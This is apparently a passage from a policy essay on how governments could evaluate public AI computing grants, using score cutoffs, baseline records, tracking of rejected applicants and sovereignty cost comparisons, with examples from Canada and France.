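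The result applies to applicants near the cutoff. The strongest winners might gain less from an award, because companies would have given them computer time anyway, or more, because they have the best uses for it. Applicants near the cutoff are the right ones to study when a government is deciding whether to make its next machine somewhat larger or smaller, since they would gain or lose a place. The design can't show whether the program as a whole should exist.

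Reviewers could also spoil the comparison by raising their favorites' scores to the cutoff. An evaluator can check for this by counting the applicants at each score. If 12 applicants have 69 and 40 have exactly 70, reviewers have probably been rounding up. A cleaner method is to draw lots among applicants in a middle band, such as 65 to 75, while funding everyone above it and rejecting everyone below it.

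The design requires the operator to turn some applicants away. If everyone gets a fifth of what they asked for, there is no cutoff. The operator could still use one for the largest awards and share out the rest. Canada can still decide whether to use a cutoff, because its current call covers only building the supercomputer, and a separate "service layer" will presumably handle the users. Publishing a score and cutoff would also settle early the argument over sharing that delayed the CAD 40 million project.

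### Records to start before the first award

Evaluators of Britain's AI grants could not use rejected applicants as a comparison group. A computing program can avoid this problem by collecting a small amount of data from every applicant.

The evaluator should first collect a baseline covering each group's publications, released models, staff and computer time for the three years before the application. If winners and rejected applicants near the cutoff differed before the awards, the scores were not as arbitrary as the method assumes.

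Evaluators then need to follow rejected applicants for as long as the winners, so consent to this should be a condition of applying. The most important thing to ask rejected applicants is whether they got computer time elsewhere. Suppose 20 of the 100 rejected groups in the example bought or borrowed an equivalent amount. The program would still have added 15 successes, because those alternatives would exist without it. But the awards would have given only 80 more groups the use of a large computer, so the effect of the computer time itself would be 15 divided by 0.8, or about 19 additional successes per 100 groups.

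The data should also include researchers who move abroad, as a proper retention rate does. If 10 of the winners' 60 successes happen in another country, and 5 of the 45 expected without the awards would have, the domestic gain is 10 instead of 15, and the cost of each additional success rises to €5 million. A government that cares about science in general will prefer the figure that counts successes in any country, but one that promised to build a national industry should report the domestic figure.

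The operator's logs already attribute hours to projects, so the program could measure safety work by publishing the share of hours spent testing models and studying their failures. For every large model trained on the machine, it could also record whether outside testers examined it before release, what faults they found and which repairs passed a second test. Public computing can increase the dangers as well as reduce them, since nobody can recall an openly released model once people have downloaded it. If winners release twice as many powerful models as rejected applicants but test them no more often, evaluators should report this next to the count of successes.

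### Objections to the design

Small samples are the most serious practical problem. With 100 winners and 100 rejected applicants, the estimate of 15 additional successes has a margin of about 14 either way, and adjusting for scores widens it. The true number could be between 1 and 29, so each additional success could cost anywhere from under €2 million to €50 million. Governments can narrow this range by keeping the same scoring rules and definition of success over several rounds. After four rounds, with 400 applicants on each side, it would be roughly 8 to 22 additional successes per 100 awards, or €2.3 million to €6.3 million each. Several countries could also agree on common rules and pool their data. Neither approach works for a program that makes 13 very large awards, or for a subsidy to a single company, like Cohere's. For those, careful case studies are the best available evidence,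 and governments should present them as such.

Spillovers distort the comparison because rejected groups can use winners' results. BLOOM was open to anyone, including researchers who never got time on Jean Zay. If five of the 45 successes expected without the awards happened only because rejected groups used winners' open models, the true figure is 40, and the program added at least 20 successes instead of 15. The comparison can also overstate the program's effect if winners hire away the rejected groups' best students. Evaluators could roughly estimate both effects by asking every applicant which models and datasets they used and tracking who hired whom. They would still miss wider benefits, such as a start-up that opens in Bristol because the machine is there.

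A more fundamental objection is that governments buy these machines for reasons other than research results. ISED defines sovereign computing infrastructure as a system located in Canada and governed by Canadians. In September 2025, France's armed forces opened a classified supercomputer that has no internet connection and cost €600 million, 13 times the cost of Jean Zay's fourth extension. That machine is closer to an insurance policy, and no comparison of successful applicants could measure its value.

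But sovereignty has drawbacks that a government can and should measure, as France's health data platform shows. The state set up the platform in 2019 to give researchers access to the nation's medical records, and hosted it on an American company's cloud. In October 2020 France's highest administrative court found that it could not fully rule out requests for the data from American intelligence services. The government promised to move to a European host within two years but missed the deadline, and the platform ran at a fraction of its intended scale. The Cour des comptes found that people had kept debating where to host the data without weighing the actual risks against the medical and economic benefits of using it.

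For computing, the comparison can be simple. In a hypothetical case, a public machine costs €3 per processor hour in total and a commercial provider charges €2. A government that uses 20 million hours a year then pays an extra €20 million a year for control, and ministers can decide whether control is worth that much. They should also ask how much control they get, for example how long the machine would keep running if a foreign supplier stopped providing parts and software. Jean Zay's latest extension has a European manufacturer but runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. Macmillan concludes that Canada's plan is an investment in domestic infrastructure and should be named and judged as one. That seems right for the parts that give researchers computer time, which are also the parts a supply cutoff could test.

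Results after three years would largely come too late to help run the machine itself, as officials may object in such a fast-moving field. Quarterly figures on hours and waiting times are better for that. The cutoff is for finding out whether free computer time leads to work that would not otherwise happen, a question governments will face again with each new machine. Canada could start with the existing systems it is expanding with CAD 200 million. If it scored applicants for those systems from 2027, it would have three years of results before the new supercomputer's target date.
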